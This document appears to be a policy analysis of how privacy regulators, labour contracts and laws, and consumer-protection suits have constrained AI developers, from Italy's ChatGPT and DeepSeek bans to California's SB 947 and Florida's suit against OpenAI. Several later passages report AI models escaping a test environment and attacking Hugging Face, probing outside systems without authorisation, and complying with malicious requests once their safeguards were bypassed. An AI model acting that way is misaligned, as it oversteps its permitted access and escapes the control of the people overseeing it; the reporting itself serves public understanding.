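The Garante's board met OpenAI's managers by video on 5 April. Six days later, its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions for suspending the ban, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain its training to everyone whose data it had collected, including people who had never used ChatGPT. It had to let people in Italy object to the use of their data and have false information about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, erased. OpenAI could no longer rely on its contract with users to justify training on their conversations. It needed either their consent or "legitimate interest", a legal basis that weighs a company's purpose against people's rights. The remaining conditions included an age gate, a plan for proper age checks, and an information campaign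 in the Italian media.

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy the same day. Some of its compliance was minimal. It chose legitimate interest as its legal basis, provided opt-out forms and asked new users for their date of birth. It said it was still researching how to correct false information. It arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and bought space in two papers for the media campaign. The Garante rejected the campaign because OpenAI had not agreed the content with it beforehand.

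None of the nine conditions dealt with what ChatGPT could help users do. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the ban, along with a report on tests of whether the model could give dangerous chemical advice or copy itself without human help. The Garante's first questions to OpenAI were about how ChatGPT worked, what the company told people about their data, how it kept out young children, and the March bug.

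In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month publicity campaign. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 data breach to it, had not identified a legal basis before it began training, and had broken the rules on transparency and age checks. The fine was about 0.25% of the $6.6 billion OpenAI had raised from investors the month before.

### How an Irish subsidiary ended the case

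A civil court in Rome, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled the fine in March 2026 because it held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland. It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the bug, and in February 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission recognised it as the company's European establishment. The Garante had formally begun proceedings three weeks earlier but did not issue its decision until November. It sent the continuing violations to Ireland but argued that it could still punish those that had ended before February. The court disagreed, holding that a change of establishment moves the case if it happens before the authority's final decision.

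*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment, casts doubt on whether the Irish authority can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI's subsidiary counted as an establishment, because Ireland had no connection to OpenAI when ChatGPT launched. If the Irish authority cannot punish that conduct, no regulator can. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* assumes that the open questions are now for Ireland to decide, at least in principle. The gap is limited to violations that have ended, but regulators know least about a new AI product, and most need to be able to act, when it launches.

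Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) points out that the annulled decision was the only final one any European authority had issued on ChatGPT's launch. Spain, Poland, France and several German states had also opened investigations. But the article credits regulators with changes that did not depend on a fine, including those OpenAI made within weeks of the Italian ban.

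Ireland has since obtained similar results by negotiating and by going to court. In June 2024, its authority persuaded Meta to pause plans to train AI on public posts by adults in the EU. Meta went ahead in May 2025 with clearer notices, easier ways to object, and filters on what its models produced. In August 2024, the authority asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

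Such measures can cut off a source of data without slowing the developer much. Meta kept releasing new Llama models during its pause, including Llama 4 in April 2025, which suggests that European posts were useful but not essential.

### DeepSeek and the limits of a privacy ban

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded free app on Apple's US App Store. On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian stores and was not subject to the GDPR. The Garante found that Italians could still reach the chatbot through its website, so its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately. The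 Garante found, among other violations, that DeepSeek's privacy policy was incomplete and available only in English, that the company had no representative in the EU, and that storing the data in China broke the GDPR's security rules.

Concern about the Chinese state was more explicit in Germany. The Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) warned that Chinese authorities have "extensive access rights" to data held by Chinese companies. In May, she had asked DeepSeek to withdraw its German apps, stop sending data to China or meet the legal conditions for doing so. When DeepSeek did none of these, she reported the apps to Apple and Google. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) describes how security agencies acted on the same worry under their own powers. The US Department of Defense, NASA and governments from Australia to Denmark restricted DeepSeek on official devices or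 systems.

The security concern was hard to address under privacy law. The Berlin commissioner relied on the GDPR's rules on transfers, which regulators usually apply when one organisation sends data to another abroad, but DeepSeek collected data directly from its users. IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question* raises the question of whether the transfer argument was legally precise or confused, and Christakis and Raj suggest that some regulators mixed up two sets of rules. The Garante relied on the general duty to keep data secure, which seems a more solid basis because it applies however a company obtained the data.

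DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea's regulator than with Italy's. The Korean regulator suspended new downloads in February 2025 and later found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to another Chinese company, Beijing Volcano Engine, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules*. DeepSeek blocked those transfers, and downloads resumed within ten weeks. Christakis and Raj attribute this greater cooperation partly to the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement. The Italian ban was still in force a year later. DeepSeek's share of Western markets stayed low, but its worldwide downloads rose by 960 per cent in nine months. Christakis and Raj also find it ironic that restricting a Chinese company may have made Europeans more dependent on American ones.

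DeepSeek had also published its model's weights, so anyone in Italy could download the model and run it without sending data to China. The ban on the chatbot left the model available, including to people who wanted to misuse it. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The Garante could not have acted on that weakness, because it was not a privacy violation.

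### When a model itself contains personal data

While negotiating with Meta, the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, for guidance on AI models. One question was whether the GDPR still applies after training ends. The law does not cover anonymous information, and Hamburg's authority had argued in July 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, only statistical relationships between fragments of words.

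In Opinion 28/2024, the Board said authorities should judge case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model qualifies only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract the data from it, and very unlikely that a user could obtain the data through ordinary questions, even by accident. Authorities should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else might reasonably use. Evidence of memorisation also mattered a great deal in the London and Munich courts, which reached different results on whether a model contains copies of copyrighted works.

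The Opinion gives developers a reason to test their own models by attacking them. To show that a model is anonymous, a developer can document how well it resists attempts to make it repeat training data or to discover whether a particular person's data was in the training set. The techniques overlap with those that safety testers use, but these privacy tests don't check for other dangers, such as whether the model will explain how to make a nerve agent.

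The Board also accepted that legitimate interest could justify training if the developer has a lawful purpose, needs the data for that purpose and does not override people's rights. If training was unlawful, an authority can order the developer to erase the dataset or even the model. Companies that deploy somebody else's model should make appropriate checks on how its developer trained it.

Courts may give the Opinion considerable weight, although it does not bind companies directly. The Rome court called a 2019 EDPB opinion "soft law" but still based much of its judgment on it.

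### American orders to delete models

The FTC had already required some American companies to delete models. In 2021, it settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had misled some customers about this feature and kept photos from closed accounts. It had to delete those photos and the models it had trained on users' pictures. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built with data it had collected from children without their parents' consent. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a similar order in 2023, after its facial recognition had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters.

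Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, because the company gives up both the data and what it gained from it. It is a much greater threat to a frontier developer than a €15 million fine, since training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But these cases involved specialised systems and ended in settlements, so they did not establish whether a court would order a developer to destroy a general-purpose model because a small part of its training data was unlawful.

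Deletion would also be an unreliable safety measure. A developer could train an equally capable model on other data, and nobody could recall copies of an open model that people had already downloaded. In March 2023, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, made a more direct attempt by asking the FTC to stop OpenAI from releasing new commercial versions of GPT-4, as WilmerHale reported. OpenAI later released several new versions.

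### Europe's plan to loosen the rules

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. Under the proposal, companies could rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, as long as people's rights do not outweigh that interest and anyone can object without giving a reason. Developers could keep small amounts of sensitive data, such as health information, that remained in a training set despite their efforts to remove it. The proposal would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that information about someone would not count as personal for a company with no reasonable means of identifying them.

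The proposed change on legitimate interest would mainly make developers' legal position more certain, because the Garante had already offered OpenAI that basis in 2023 and the EDPB accepted it a year later. The narrower definition of personal data might have a larger effect, since developers could argue that the GDPR no longer covered much of their training text.

The Commission put these GDPR changes in a separate bill from its amendments to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The AI Act amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The GDPR changes need their own approval from the European Parliament and national governments, and were still a proposal in May, when PPC Land covered the Rome judgment.

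Privacy enforcement may have helped create this opposition. PPC Land attributes the proposal partly to years of inconsistent enforcement across the EU. It also reports former European Central Bank president Mario Draghi's argument that the GDPR has raised European companies' data costs by about 20 per cent compared with those of American companies. If so, early privacy cases made it politically harder to argue for stricter AI rules, because opponents could cite them as examples of regulation that looked expensive and achieved little.

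### Switching between privacy and copyright

A post on a web forum can be both a copyrighted work and personal data. Solow-Niederman uses the term "doctrinal collapse" for what can happen when two bodies of law apply to the same thing, the boundary between them blurs, and their purposes cannot be reconciled. Copyright treats the post as something an owner can sell, while privacy law is about the person it describes. Once the boundary blurs, a company can call the post either a copyrighted work or personal data, whichever suits it.

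Solow-Niederman distinguishes collapse from a loophole, where no law applies, and from regulatory arbitrage, where a company arranges its business to come under more favourable rules. Collapse is a weakness in the law that makes such opportunism possible. She blames much of it on the design of privacy law, because American law in particular relies on people agreeing to privacy notices and gives little protection to information that is already public.

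She describes two tactics developers use. They can "buy" data from another business, as Google did when it licensed Reddit's posts in 2024, without asking the people who wrote them. Or they can "ask" their own users for broad permission in their terms of service. Both tactics favour established companies, which have the money to buy data or large numbers of users to ask.

In the *New York Times* case, OpenAI invoked privacy law against publishers who wanted its records of ChatGPT conversations as evidence that the chatbot reproduced their articles. The publishers worried that OpenAI was destroying evidence whenever it deleted chats, either routinely or at a user's request. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this would override its users' wishes and conflict with "numerous privacy laws and regulations"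 around the world, although it had itself collected personal information from across the web without asking.

The duty to preserve new chats ended that September, and the parties turned to arguing over which chats OpenAI had to disclose. The publishers had wanted 120 million conversations and OpenAI had proposed a sample of 20 million, but it then resisted handing over the full sample and offered the results of searches instead. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million with identifying details removed. Judge Stein upheld her order in January 2026.

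OpenAI's position was self-serving but not necessarily inconsistent, because someone who deletes a private conversation about an illness has a stronger claim to privacy than someone who posts about it on a public website. The judges also used familiar methods to deal with the conflict, such as sampling and removing names. OpenAI's claim that its training data is both public and confidential is still the better example of doctrinal collapse.

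### Protective technology as a way to avoid regulation

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) extend this suspicion to the technologies that companies use to protect people. They borrow a framework from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who studied how file-sharing networks such as Napster and KaZaA tried to get round copyright law. Wu distinguished using technology to avoid a law from trying to change the law, for example by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that AI companies can use technology to do both.

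The examples of avoidance come mainly from privacy. Federated learning trains a model on people's own devices, so the developer never gathers the raw data in one place. Synthetic data replaces real records with artificial ones. Both can protect people, but a company can also use them to argue that data-protection law does not apply. Encryption can likewise spare a company from answering official requests for messages, because the company cannot read them.

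Yew and Judge give open models, safety evaluations and alignment techniques as examples of efforts to change the law. In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in response to California's proposed frontier-safety bill, SB 1047, that the science of evaluations was too new for prescriptive legislation. OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that it should help develop such evaluations. Yew and Judge think such arguments steer regulators towards voluntary standards that companies control. They do not claim that the technologies fail to protect anyone, and their argument does not depend on companies acting in bad faith.

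Later legislation supports only part of this. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them adversarially and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which became law a month later, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Companies were already doing much of this voluntarily, which probably made it easier to turn into law because they could not easily argue that it was impossible.

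SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework and decide which risks are acceptable. California's governor had vetoed the stricter SB 1047 a year earlier, and Anthropic endorsed the milder replacement. Voluntary safety practices did not prevent the law, but they seem to have shaped it in ways that companies found easier to accept.

Avoidance also has limits. Google told the EU that prioritizing privacy technologies would make it difficult to provide direct access to datasets. The final AI Act still gives authorities access to the training data of high-risk systems, although the EU has postponed the main rules for those systems until at least December 2027.

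### No change in how developers handle dangerous capabilities

Privacy regulators have imposed duties on AI developers, but none of the decisions described here required a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities or protect its weights from theft. The same is true of newer cases. In 2026, the Garante fined the chatbot company Character.AI €158,000 over how it handled data and protected minors, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*. According to PPC Land, Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that OpenAI had collected personal data for ChatGPT without valid consent.

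The investigations did produce some useful information. OpenAI told the Garante that it trained on public web pages, licensed material, and data from users and its own trainers. It said it excluded sites with large amounts of personal data and used software to remove more. A developer that can filter personal details out of its training data could plausibly filter out dangerous biological information too, but the Garante had no reason to ask about that.

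OpenAI also gave the Garante its data-protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks that a use of data poses to people. The GDPR requires one before any processing that is likely to be high-risk, but OpenAI's first draft was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch. This duty is the closest that privacy law comes to a safety review before release. An authority could perhaps stretch it to cover some forms of misuse, such as using a model to find and harass someone. Stretching it to cover a biological weapon would be much harder, because the danger would not come from how the developer handled anyone's data.

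The most promising route to stronger security is an accidental effect of the GDPR. If a model contains personal data under the test in Opinion 28/2024, the GDPR's security rules should cover its weights. Stealing the weights would then also mean taking personal data, and the developer would normally have to report the theft to the data protection authority within 72 hours. This would give European regulators a way to punish poor security at a frontier developer. But the duty would depend on whether the model contained personal data, so a developer that removed all of it would escape the duty, however dangerous its model was.

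## Labour disputes and what contracts and workplace laws show

Unions, unlike novelists and data-protection authorities, can stop work until a company agrees to a rule. But the company usually uses AI rather than builds it.

### A union contract as a private law

Under the National Labor Relations Act, a union with majority support bargains for everyone in the group it represents, including people who voted against it. The contract binds the employers that sign it. In film and television, the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers bargains for the major studios and streaming services together, so one clause about AI can cover most of Hollywood. The clause does not bind companies that did not sign the contract, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

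If an employer breaks a clause, the union files a grievance, and if the two sides cannot settle it, a private arbitrator decides it. The arbitrator can award pay or order the employer to comply, and federal courts rarely reopen the decision. Arbitration is usually faster and cheaper than a copyright suit, but an arbitrator can enforce only what the contract contains.

Union contracts typically last about three years, and unions usually promise not to strike during that time. After a contract expires, the employer must keep most of its terms in place during negotiations, but can impose its final offer if the talks reach a genuine deadlock. A union may therefore have to win the same AI clause again every few years, whereas a statute normally stays in force until it is repealed. The union's main leverage is the threat of a strike, which weakens as AI becomes able to do more of the strikers'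 work.

### What the Hollywood clauses restrict

In 2023, the Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days and the performers' union, SAG-AFTRA, for 118. AI was one of several issues in both strikes. It was the main issue when SAG-AFTRA's video-game performers struck from July 2024 to June 2025. In the performers' agreements, a digital replica is an AI or computer-made copy of a real performer's voice or appearance.

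| | Screenwriters, 2023 | Film and TV actors, 2023 | Video-game performers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | AI text cannot count as a writer's work or as source material | No AI clause | No AI clause |
| Consent | A company cannot require a writer to use AI | Required for a replica, with a reasonably specific description of its use | Required for a replica, and performers can suspend it during a strike |
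| Disclosure | A company must tell writers if material it gives them came from AI | A company must notify the union before a synthetic performer takes a human's role | A company must tell performers how it will use a replica |
| Pay | A writer who reworks AI text gets the terms of a first writer | Pay for the days the actor would have worked | Payment for new material made with a replica |

The credit rule matters financially because credits help determine how much a writer earns. A studio normally pays less for a rewrite than for an original script, and a writer who adapts somebody else's story receives a lesser credit. Without the rule, a studio could generate a rough draft with AI, call it source material and hire a writer cheaply to fix it. The rule still allows the studio to generate the draft, but removes much of the saving.

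The actors' pay clause works in a similar way. If a studio scans an actor and uses the replica in a scene that would have taken two days to film, it owes the actor two days' pay. A replica made from old footage without the actor's participation also requires consent, but the two sides negotiate the fee. A studio doesn't need anyone's consent to use a synthetic performer, which resembles no identifiable person. It has to offer to bargain with the union over payment, but the union has no veto.

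None of these clauses controls how an AI developer trains or tests a model. The Writers Guild and the studios left open whether studios could train models on members' scripts, and the guild reserved the right to argue that they could not. In December 2024, the guild urged the studios to sue technology companies that had trained models on the studios' films and programmes. The guild needed the studios to sue because they owned the copyrights and its contract gave it no claim against the developers.

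Consent clauses also don't protect performers who lose work to a replica of someone else. In May 2025, SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board over an AI-generated Darth Vader voice in the game *Fortnite*. The family of James Earl Jones, the original voice, had agreed to it. The union objected that the company had replaced the work of performers who used to imitate Jones without first bargaining with the union.

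The 2023 film and television agreements ran until 1 May 2026 for writers and 30 June 2026 for actors, so the table shows what the strikes won, and the terms may have changed since. Before the 2026 talks, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator suggested a charge on synthetic performers. People in the industry called it the "Tilly tax", after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" that its makers had promoted the previous autumn. The charge would make synthetic performers less attractive to studios but would not change what the underlying models could do.

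### Human operators in heavy trucks

Hollywood's unions argued mainly about pay and control over their members' work. The Teamsters, which represents many truck drivers, has argued that keeping a person in the cab protects everybody on the road. In 2023, California's legislature passed a Teamsters-backed bill, AB 316, that would have required a trained human operator in self-driving vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he considered it unnecessary, since the state's Department of Motor Vehicles already had the power to regulate such trucks. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024.

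The rule requiring a human operator is a good test of whether a labour coalition's safety argument is sincere, because the same clause would protect drivers' jobs and, if the argument is right, other road users. AB 316 contained some evidence of sincerity, since it would have required the DMV to report on the trucks' safety after several years of testing and recommend whether to keep the operator. Sponsors who wanted only to protect jobs would have had little reason to ask for such a recommendation. But it would have taken effect only if legislators acted on it, and the Teamsters have considerable influence over them.

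According to Herger's *US Drivers' Union Sues California DMV About Autonomous Truck Regulation* (2026), California began allowing tests of driverless heavy trucks in April 2026. The new rules let companies seek permits to test the trucks and to put them into service (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026). The Teamsters sued on 5 August, and Kodiak, a self-driving truck company, received the first test permit within about a week. In *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (2026), DiFeliciantonio expects the next governor to have to choose between organised labour and a priority of the technology industry because of the dispute.

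Reports differ on how many jobs the Teamsters think are at risk. *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) gives about 400,000, while *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (Carscoops, 2026) gives 200,000. California has roughly 200,000 heavy-truck drivers, so nearly all of them would have to lose their jobs to reach even the lower figure, and the higher one must include other workers. Both are better read as upper limits than as forecasts.

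The union also claims that the state enacted the rules improperly (KFI AM 640's *California Sued By Teamsters Over Self-Driving Truck Rules* (2026)). That claim is easier for a court to rule on than whether driverless trucks are good for workers. As with the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant, a win on procedure might delay the technology without preventing it, since the agency could correct its mistakes and issue much the same rules. R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026), an opinion piece from a free-market think tank, calls the union's new course "obstructionist" and contrasts it with its history of adapting to new vehicles. That criticism is fair if driverless trucks are at least as safe as human drivers, but nobody yet knows whether they are.

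### Why robotaxi data do not settle the matter

The best crash evidence comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. Its published safety data cover more than 100 million driverless miles, over which its cars were involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Such a large difference over so many miles is unlikely to be due to chance.

Waymo did the analysis itself, though it publishes much of the underlying crash data. The crash rate for human drivers is harder to establish than Waymo's because people don't report every minor crash, so researchers have to estimate the missing ones. The result also covers injuries, not deaths. American drivers average about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so we would expect only one or two deaths over that distance in ordinary driving, too few to measure a difference in fatal crashes with any precision.

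Trucks spend much of their time on motorways, while Waymo's cars have done most of their driving on city streets. In an earlier study of 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers found one of the largest improvements at intersections, where injury crashes between vehicles fell by 96 per cent. Motorways have no ordinary intersections, so trucks could gain little of that advantage there. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because some of its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The same mistake could be far more dangerous in a loaded truck, which can weigh 20 times as much as a car and needs longer to stop.

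Trucking companies have much less evidence of their own. Crashes involving large trucks kill more than 5,000 people a year in the United States, or roughly 1.7 for every 100 million miles that trucks travel. By a common statistical rule, which divides three by the rate to beat, a company would need to drive about 180 million miles without a fatal crash to be 95 per cent confident that its rate was lower. Aurora, which began driverless deliveries in Texas in 2025, reported passing 100,000 driverless miles that October, far short of that distance. Companies can learn sooner from minor crashes and simulations, but they must then assume that these predict fatal crashes.

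This uncertainty does not show that a human operator would help. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety operator was looking at a phone. People are bad at watching a machine when they rarely have to intervene, and they may get worse as the machine improves. If driverless trucks turn out to be much safer, a permanent rule requiring operators would still save jobs but could lead to more deaths by making driverless trucks too expensive to replace ordinary ones. A rule that expired once companies met a stated safety standard would avoid much of that harm, though the Teamsters would have less reason to support it.

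The dispute over autonomous trucks has nonetheless spread well beyond the union. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes public wariness and lawsuits as the technology moves from testing to deployment.

### The No Robo Bosses Act

California's unions had more success with a rule about managers, although their first attempt failed. SB 7 would have regulated how employers use AI in hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025, objecting that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even "the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reported. He also wanted to see how well existing regulations worked first, according to the CHRO Association, an employers' group.

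The bill's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, followed it in 2026 with SB 947. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version would have let workers obtain a copy of the last 12 months of their data and stopped employers from relying mainly on customer ratings. It also covered "deactivation", the usual term for an app company removing a driver. Legislators dropped the ratings rule, replaced the copy of the data with a description, and took deactivation out of the main duties. The bill then passed the Assembly by 53 votes to 14 and the Senate by 28 to 10 (California Senate), and Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026.

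The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, applies from 1 July 2027 to automated systems that produce a score, classification or recommendation about people. An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate the system's output, or finds it inaccurate or misleading, the employer may not use the output. Employees must receive written notice and can ask for a description of their data. Employers may not use these systems to infer protected characteristics, such as religion, or to predict who will exercise legal rights and then punish them for it.

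The Act does not define "primarily", so an employer could say that a manager made the decision and the software only advised. The Act partly deals with this by shifting the burden of proof. Once somebody shows that the employer used an automated system in the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Human review could still be a formality, because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the score. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and employees may also be able to seek damages.

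Unions and employers can waive the whole Act in a contract, provided that the waiver is explicit and the contract protects workers from "algorithmic management". Unions can therefore offer a waiver as a concession in bargaining, and unionised employers can gain an exemption that their non-union competitors cannot. This is the kind of benefit Yandle's theory predicts for an organised ally in a law with a broader moral purpose. A union can also use the waiver to obtain better protection than the Act provides.

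The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) sponsored or co-sponsored four of the laws Newsom signed that day, including SB 947. The other three require more information about layoffs caused by AI, ban AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms, and forbid employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions. Newsom vetoed two other AI bills that unions wanted, both on health care (Johnson, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, 2026). One of them, SB 903, dealt with AI in psychotherapy (The Professions Cloud, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*, 2026) and, according to Lau and colleagues, would have restricted replacing mental health workers with AI. But Newsom did sign AB 1979, which keeps clinical decisions with licensed professionals.

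Unions won seven of the nine AI bills on their list. Johnson notes that labour leaders had told Newsom the bills would affect their support if he ran for president. This issue linkage, between a signature and a future endorsement, may explain the change since 2025 just as well as the narrower wording does. It did not require an unlikely coalition. The California Farm Bureau, which opposed both the workplace surveillance bill and SB 947, reports in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) that the surveillance bill passed the state Senate on a party-line vote. Unions in Republican-controlled states would need other allies.

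### Whether AI safety should put work first

In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue that protecting workers should be a central part of AI safety, not just an allied cause. They say the field concentrates on misuse and rogue systems, while the greatest immediate danger may be to people's livelihoods and control over their working lives. They expect AI to replace workers faster than societies can adapt and to concentrate the gains among a few companies. They also worry that students will learn less and that models trained on creative work will reduce its value.

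The evidence in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* is uneven. The paper cites research that found online job posts for writing and coding fell by 21 per cent after ChatGPT's launch, which is a direct sign of lost work, though in one kind of labour market. It also relies on a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers for the claim that AI mainly benefits the best scientists. A month after *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* appeared, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Toner-Rodgers had been a student, announced that it had no confidence in the data in his paper.

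Hazra and colleagues recommend unemployment insurance, retraining, watermarks on AI-generated content, a larger role for workers in AI policy, and royalties for people whose work developers train on. One method they favour, drawn from game theory, would pay each copyright owner according to the average difference their work makes when added to other owners' work. They share PauseAI's aim of restricting unlicensed training but do not call for a general slowdown as it does, because development might move elsewhere.

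One objection is that rules on jobs decide who gains from AI but do not prevent loss of control. Even if a developer paid royalties to every author and governments retrained every displaced worker, the developer's model might still escape its operators' control. Lau and colleagues recount that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed cases in which their models had broken into or probed outside systems without authorisation. SB 947 would not have applied to any of these cases, because none involved using a model to discipline staff.

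Hazra and colleagues reply that catastrophe can also build gradually. They borrow the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as a sudden AI takeover, and accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until it cannot cope with a crisis. They also cite Kulveit and colleagues' argument that people influence institutions partly because those institutions need their labour. A government that depends on workers has a reason to listen to them, and that reason weakens if AI can replace them.

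This reply rebuts the claim that work has nothing to do with control, but it does not support all of their remedies. A displaced translator who receives royalties has an income but can no longer put pressure on anyone by refusing to work. If the concern is political power, rules that keep people in a position to refuse or overrule a decision seem more relevant than compensation. Some of their proposals could also increase other risks. They want developers to release model weights and data openly, which would weaken the dominance of large companies but also let anyone remove a model's safeguards.

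### Duties for employers and a broader meaning of safety

Contracts and workplace laws have created more binding duties than the privacy cases did, but almost all of these duties fall on employers. Those most relevant to severe risks put a specified kind of person in charge, such as a clinician who makes the final decision. Legislators could copy that approach by giving someone at a frontier company the legal authority to halt a model. Managers who can reject a performance score and actors who can refuse a replica do not have that authority.

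The new information is about the economy. California's law on AI layoffs also directs a state agency to study AI's effect on hiring and the workforce, which should give legislators better evidence than competing estimates of how many truck drivers will lose their jobs. The study will not show whether a model can help someone make a weapon. These rules have also done little to slow frontier development. A human-operator rule would delay only one use of AI, and Hollywood is too small a customer for its contracts to affect how quickly OpenAI or Anthropic trains new models.

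There is little sign that labour bills took votes or time from safety law in California. Newsom signed laws on independent AI evaluators and auditors three weeks before he acted on SB 947, according to Lau and colleagues. On the same day he acted on SB 947, he signed a bill that requires gene-synthesis companies to check their customers and the genetic material they send out. SAG-AFTRA had also supported SB 1047, the frontier-safety bill that he vetoed in 2024.

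The greater danger may be confusion about what counts as safety. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, presented the bathroom surveillance ban and the gene-synthesis law as parts of a single "AI safety framework". A governor who can satisfy the demand for AI safety with popular workplace rules has less reason to sign an unpopular law on frontier models.

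## Consumer-protection and antitrust cases against AI developers

Consumer-protection law applies to companies that sell AI, unlike workplace laws, which mostly apply to companies that use it. In 2026, American officials used consumer law against developers, first over people's conversations with chatbots and then over tests of models not yet on sale. In September, four subscribers used antitrust law for the opposite purpose, suing four developers for allegedly agreeing to slow down.

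Every state bans deceptive business practices, and most ban unfair ones too. Deception means misleading customers about something that matters to them. A practice can be unfair even if no one makes a false statement. Under the test Florida relies on, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury, consumers could not reasonably have avoided that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. A state attorney general can sue under these laws without representing any particular victim.

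### Florida's request to stop new models

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman of marketing ChatGPT as safe for teenagers while knowing that it could encourage self-harm, violence and addiction. The ten counts include deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, defective design, and public nuisance, an old claim against conduct that endangers the health or safety of a whole community.

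Severe risk plays a small part in the complaint. The state cites warnings of human extinction from OpenAI's own leaders as evidence that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits. It also argues that OpenAI could have designed a safer product by running the tests its scientists recommended. But the state requested conventional remedies in June: damages, fines of up to $10,000 per violation, parental consent before OpenAI collects young children's data, and an end to misleading safety claims.

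In July, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 28 September, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. He also asked the court to keep minors off ChatGPT. His lawyers cited the Hugging Face attack and later incidents, and argued that OpenAI's leaders had publicly endorsed a slowdown: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

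Florida's consumer law allows an injunction against anyone who is breaking it or likely to. Before granting a temporary injunction, a judge considers whether the state will probably win, whether waiting would cause harm that money could not repair, and what serves the public interest. The state's request about minors fits this test much better than its request about new models. Training an unreleased model is not a sale in Florida, and OpenAI did not mislead Hugging Face as a customer. Public nuisance law is a more promising basis for the request about new models because it protects people who never bought the product, but the state would still have to show a danger to Floridians. The judge would also have to decide what counts as an independent guardrail without guidance from the consumer statute.

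OpenAI had earlier moved Florida's lawsuit to federal court, and the state asked to have it sent back, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida filed its September motion in the county court where the case began. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* lists the motion as under deliberation.

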